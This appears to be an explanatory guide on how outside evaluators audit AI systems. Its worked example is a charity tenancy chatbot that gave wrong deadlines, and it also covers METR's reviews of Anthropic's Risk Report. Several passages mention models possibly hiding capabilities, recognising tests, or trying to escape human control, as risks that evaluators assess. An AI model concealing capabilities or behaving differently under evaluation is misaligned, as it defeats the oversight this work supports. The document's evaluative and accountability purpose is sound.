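| Access | "We had a test copy, 200 logged conversations and the change records. The developer did not answer our questions about its filters." | Assuming that the evaluators looked everywhere |
| Method | "400 questions, asked three times. The protocol and test record are in the annex." | Trusting a result that nobody can repeat |
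| Findings | "24 wrong dates in the first run, 17 of them too late. The charity's limit was 3%." | Giving a number with nothing to judge it by |
| Uncertainty | "The true error rate is probably between 4.1% and 8.8%. The Polish result rests on only 40 questions." | Reading too much into a small sample |
| Disagreement | "The engineer would restore dates once staff have made the repairs. The solicitor would wait for a retest." | Hiding a choice that the trustees should make |
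| Redactions | "The charity removed the words that trigger the filter. Our conclusions do not depend on them." | Suspecting a cover-up, or missing one |
| Expiry | "These findings apply to instructions version 14 and the model version in the annex. They lapse on 31 March 2027 at the latest." | Quoting the report about a different chatbot |

A report needs an entry on redactions even if there were none. Otherwise readers cannot tell whether the company removed nothing or forbade the evaluator to mention what it removed. METR gave the dates of its assessment, 16 February to 16 March 2026, at the top of its *Frontier Risk Report*. It also stated there that, apart from the redactions noted in the report, the companies had redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions.

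The full report should go to whoever can order a repair. For a large developer, *Frontier AI Auditing* names the board, the executives and in some cases regulators, while the public gets a summary or a redacted version. The charity's trustees and funder should receive everything except tenants' details. The developer needs the passages about its model. Tenants need a few lines in English and Polish on the page where they open the chatbot, such as "In October the chatbot gave a wrong date about once in every 17 questions. It no longer gives dates. Please phone us."

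Some companies report only that a review took place. This is of little use to outsiders, because a company could truthfully say so even if the result was terrible.

### From the draft to the retest

The solicitor finishes marking on 22 October and phones the director the same day, without waiting for the draft, because tenants are still receiving wrong dates. The report then goes through the steps below, each of which can fail in a way that outsiders may be able to spot.

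| Step | What should happen | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Factual correction | The company has a fixed time to point out errors, with evidence | A finding becomes milder and nobody can name the new fact |
| Redaction | The company removes only the kinds of information listed in the contract | Bad results disappear while equally sensitive good ones stay |
| Conclusions | The evaluator alone decides them | The company can edit or veto the text |
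| Publication | The report appears by an agreed date | It is still "under review" months later |
| Written response | The company accepts or rejects each recommendation and gives an owner and a date | The owner is "the team" and the date is "ongoing" |
| Retest | Somebody other than the person who made the repair tests it on new questions | The company closes the finding because the work is finished |
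| Escalation | An unresolved danger goes to the board, then to a regulator | The concern returns to the manager who approved the launch |

If the charity shows that the draft names the wrong version of the instructions, the solicitor should correct it. If the director asks her to change "exceeded the limit" to "slightly exceeded the limit", she should refuse, because 6% is twice the 3% limit and the director has offered no new fact.

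A company may also correct its own document after an evaluator criticises it. Readers then need to know which version the evaluator judged. In March 2026 METR (2026) wrote separate reviews of two versions of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, so anyone can compare the first version with the second. METR also promised to update its reviews if the public version changed in a way that affected its opinions.

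METR has also accepted weaker terms. For its summary of tests on Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) wrote the first draft, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. METR disclosed this arrangement at the top of the page. Its approval means that it stood by everything in the published version, but readers cannot tell whether the draft was more critical.

When a company responds to recommendations in writing, others can check whether it follows through. Charnock and colleagues want a senior employee to be formally accountable for the response. They also want the company to publish a list of the recommendations it will adopt, a plan for adopting them and regular progress reports. A company may have good reasons to reject a recommendation, and publishing those reasons lets the evaluator answer them.

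For escalation, they name existing bodies, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. The solicitor would go to the chair of trustees, then to the funder, and finally to the Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales. She should agree in advance what would trigger escalation. For instance, if the trigger were the director leaving the dates switched on for five working days after her phone call, she could go to the chair without having to decide whether she was overreacting.

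### METR's reviews of Anthropic's Risk Report

Anthropic published its latest Risk Report on 14 August 2026, according to The Next Web. The report covers the period up to 15 July and includes a model that Anthropic used internally and did not plan to release. METR reviewed two sections of the report on very different terms.

| | October review | November review |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Catastrophic harm from misaligned models, meaning models that act against people's intentions | Catastrophic harm from AI that automates research and development |
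| Evidence | Anthropic's internal version of the report | The private report, internal data and interviews with staff |
| Anthropic's power over the text | Could veto the review or redact any part | Could redact non-public information |
| Conclusion about risk | Low | Low |
| Main reservation | The methodology | The models may already have crossed a warning threshold |

The section that METR reviewed in October rests on eight claims. Anthropic argued, for example, that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment was low. It also listed ways it could be wrong, such as models recognising tests more often than it believed.

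Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, call their work "relatively lightweight". Anthropic redacted nothing, and its comments led to minor changes but altered no conclusions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, summed up the review by saying that the reviewers questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk was low.

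Anthropic did not use its veto, but the veto still limits what readers can infer. If Anthropic had blocked a harsher review, the public might never have learned that METR had written one. Jurkovic and colleagues expected later work to have different terms, because Anthropic had hired them before it announced its new arrangements for evaluators.

For the November work, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about fifteen interviews and saw data on test scores, computing power, headcount and staff's use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly to analyse the data. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that Anthropic could decline individual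 requests, and that METR saw scores for unreleased models but did not ask to try the models themselves.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

METR was also able to compare Anthropic's public wording with its private wording. The public report said that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two, described it as more likely too high than too low, and said a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Both versions could be accurate, but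 someone who read only the public one would have thought Anthropic was further from two than its own figures implied. Only someone with access to the private report could have found this difference.

A companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), is a good example of reporting uncertainty that a statistical interval leaves out. It examined how fast Anthropic's models were improving. Most of the team thought the rate on well-specified tasks was about twice that of March 2024 to October 2025, but they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. The main analysis of test scores gave 1.9, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, while other reasonable methods gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. The interval covers uncertainty in each model's score but not the choice of which models to include.

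Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative for its conclusions. It said it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

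Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, replied on X that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. Brinsa quotes him as writing that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much". McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster.

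That reason deserves some weight, because publishing a method for faster AI research could speed up the development that Anthropic's chief executive wants to slow down. But when Anthropic announced its new arrangements in October, it said evaluators would "share evidence and reasoned conclusions". Three weeks later, readers got the conclusions without most of the best evidence, and METR admitted that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

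Cotra (2026) had warned about this in September in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. She argued that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control, and that companies rarely make claims precise enough for an auditor to verify. An evaluator of AI risk is still working out what the evidence means, unlike an accountant, who can apply known rules to secret accounts. METR's own findings support her argument. It found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently. A second evaluator or a government institute could examine the unredacted version and publish whether it agrees. Anthropic could also release the details once its rivals have advanced beyond them.

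METR's earlier work shows why an evaluator should judge the evidence separately from the conclusion. In May, METR (2026) accepted the claim in Anthropic's February report that the risk from automated research was very low, but found the report's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted a missing answer as a "no". Later evidence, including METR's own tests, persuaded METR to accept the claim. It would probably have disagreed based on the report alone. METR recommended a larger survey and measures that would give earlier warning of progress. Anthropic's private August report included such measures, though the company may have planned them anyway.

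### When findings go out of date

METR's November review appeared 113 days after the last day the Risk Report covered. METR had already published a summary of its tests of a newer Anthropic model, Claude Mythos 5.1, on 1 September. METR's *Updates*, a dated list of its publications, shows a similar summary for Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September. The review was still useful for judging how Anthropic reasons about risk, but it described models that were no longer the company's latest.

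A report can state in advance which later versions of a model it covers. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes how Anthropic argued that its assessment of two models also applied to future models within a specified scope. This saves work, provided someone outside the company can check whether a new model falls within that scope.

*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends auditing different subjects at different paces. Governance and safety culture change slowly, so auditors can examine them in depth at intervals. A new release or a serious incident should prompt a fresh review. Software should continuously monitor for changes in settings and in how the model responds.

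| Change | Effect on the October findings | Who tests again |
|---|---|---|
| An adviser corrects a spelling mistake | None | Nobody |
| The law changes one notice period | Results for that kind of notice lapse | Staff, with a new answer key |
| Staff rewrite the instructions about dates | All results on deadlines lapse | Staff, then an outside evaluator |
| The developer replaces the model | All results lapse | Staff, then an outside evaluator |
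| The chatbot starts sending letters to landlords | The evaluators never tested this | An outside evaluator, before launch |
| A tenant reports an error of a kind that passed the test | Those results are in doubt | An outside evaluator, on similar questions |

If the developer updated its model every month, the charity could not afford an outside evaluation each time. Staff could instead rerun their own questions and mark the published report "not independently retested since the model changed". An outside evaluator would return every six months, or sooner if staff found an error rate above 3%. The report also needs an expiry date, because a dozen small edits can together produce a different chatbot even if none of them alone would trigger a test.

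Expired reports should stay online with a clear label. If the charity deleted them, a tenant who had relied on the chatbot in September could not find out how well it worked then.

### Money, contracts and regulators

The charity's funder can act faster than a court. The grant agreement could require the charity to stop the chatbot from giving dates whenever an evaluator finds an error rate above 3%, and let the funder withhold a payment until the charity has fixed the chatbot and arranged a retest. The payment should not depend on the retest's result, because that would give the charity a reason to pressure the evaluator.

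Public bodies can set similar conditions when they buy AI. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that they require audits of the most capable systems, with particularly strong requirements in areas such as health and defence. A council buying a tenancy chatbot could ask bidders for their latest audit report and a list of unresolved recommendations, and reserve the right to end the contract if the supplier had concealed a serious finding. The council would learn little from asking only whether a bidder had been audited, since some audits of hiring tools in New York used invented applicants.

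An insurer that covers the charity for bad advice has its own money at stake, so it could charge more, demand repairs or refuse to cover the chatbot. Under the UK's Insurance Act 2015, an organisation buying cover must disclose the material facts it knows, so the charity would have to disclose the 6% error rate when it renewed its policy. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that insurers have asked governments to decide on exclusions for AI risks, and urges quick decisions either way. It also recommends that government contracts require the leading developers to have explicit cover. If the charity overlooked an exclusion, an injured tenant could win a court judgment that the charity cannot pay.

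Regulators can compel changes that an evaluator can only recommend, and the state laws on frontier models impose fines for breaches. But no regulator is required to read a report on this chatbot. If the trustees ignored the finding, the Charity Commission could ask them why, but only if someone reported this to it.

### Whether a good report should protect a company in court

A court deciding a negligence claim usually asks whether the organisation took reasonable care. A favourable report can help show that it did, and an unfavourable one can show when it learned of a danger. If the director had read the October report and left the dates switched on, a tenant who received a wrong date in November would have a much stronger case. The same report would provide little evidence about the case of the tenant who lost her challenge in June, because the chatbot was using an old search index then.

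Some people would go further and let a company that passes an approved audit avoid liability, or at least be presumed to have been careful. The main argument is that legal protection would encourage companies to volunteer for evaluations despite the risk that opponents will use the findings in court. Clear rules would also help companies and insurers predict their costs. Medicine has a precedent in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), where the US Supreme Court held that federal approval of a balloon catheter barred an injured patient's claims under state law.

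The precedent is weaker than it looks, because a government agency had examined the catheter under a statute that restricted such claims, whereas the company would choose and pay a private evaluator. Protection from lawsuits would also make a lenient evaluator far more valuable to the company. Before the reforms in Gujarat, a factory that hired a lenient evaluator gained only a clean report. A developer with legal immunity might save hundreds of millions, and the people it harmed would bear the loss.

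An audit can also miss precautions that nobody has yet thought to require. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, a US appeals court held the owners of two tugs liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs lacked working radios, although few tug owners supplied them. If compliance with common practice had been a complete defence, the owners would have had less reason to buy radios. AI practice is changing faster than shipping did, so a fixed list of approved tests would soon be out of date.

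Treating the report as evidence seems the better compromise. It should count in the charity's favour if the evaluator was independent, the evaluation tested the kind of failure that caused the harm, the findings had not expired, and the charity had acted on the recommendations. A good score on English questions should not help the charity defend a claim by a tenant who asked in Polish. This gives a careful organisation some benefit from being evaluated, though less certainty than immunity would.

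The evaluators also risk being sued by someone who relied on their report. English courts have limited such claims since *Caparo v Dickman* (1990), in which the House of Lords held that a company's auditors owed no duty to outside investors who had used the accounts to decide whether to buy shares. The solicitor should state whom the report is for and what they may use it to decide, but should not use that statement to disclaim the findings altogether.

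### A corrective-action record for the chatbot

The final report reaches the trustees and the funder on 10 November. The charity opens a record for its main finding and publishes it without the tenants' details.

| Field | Entry on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Finding | Wrong dates in answer to 24 of 400 questions (6%), against a limit of 3% |
| Immediate action | The director switched off dates on 23 October. The chatbot now links to the guidance page and offers an adviser. |
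| Causes | Nine errors: page 131, on housing association notices, had the wrong period after an edit on 3 August. Seven: the tenant mentioned two dates and the chatbot used the wrong one. Eight: no shared cause. |
| Repairs | Head of advice corrected page 131 on 26 October. By 18 December, the charity's own engineer will make the chatbot confirm the date of the notice before it calculates a deadline. |
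| Prevention | Since 1 December a second adviser has checked every edit to a notice period. Owner: head of advice. |
| People affected | 118 conversations used the faulty page. Staff phoned the 40 tenants who had left a number. Three had missed a deadline; the charity referred them to an outside solicitor and told its insurer. |
| Retest | The university law clinic, by 26 February 2027, using the 50 questions held back and 350 new ones. Five wrong dates or fewer is a pass. |
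| Escalation | If the chatbot fails, or nobody has tested it by 31 March, the chair of trustees reports to the funder. |
| Status | Open. Only the trustees can close it. |

Correcting page 131 would have removed nine errors and left 15 in 400, or 3.75%, still above the limit. Making both repairs might reduce the errors to eight in 400, or 2%. But staff designed the repairs after reading those questions, so only testing them on new questions can show whether they work.

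The pass mark is strict. Five errors in 400 would put the whole 95% interval just below 3%. A chatbot with a true error rate of 2% would average eight errors and pass only about one time in five. Meanwhile, about 2,000 tenants a month ask about deadlines and the advisers can take 600 of them, so up to 1,400 get a link and have to work out the date themselves, and some will get it wrong. The trustees might reasonably decide that a chatbot with a 2% error rate would serve these tenants better. If so, they should change the pass mark and record their reasons before the students run the test.
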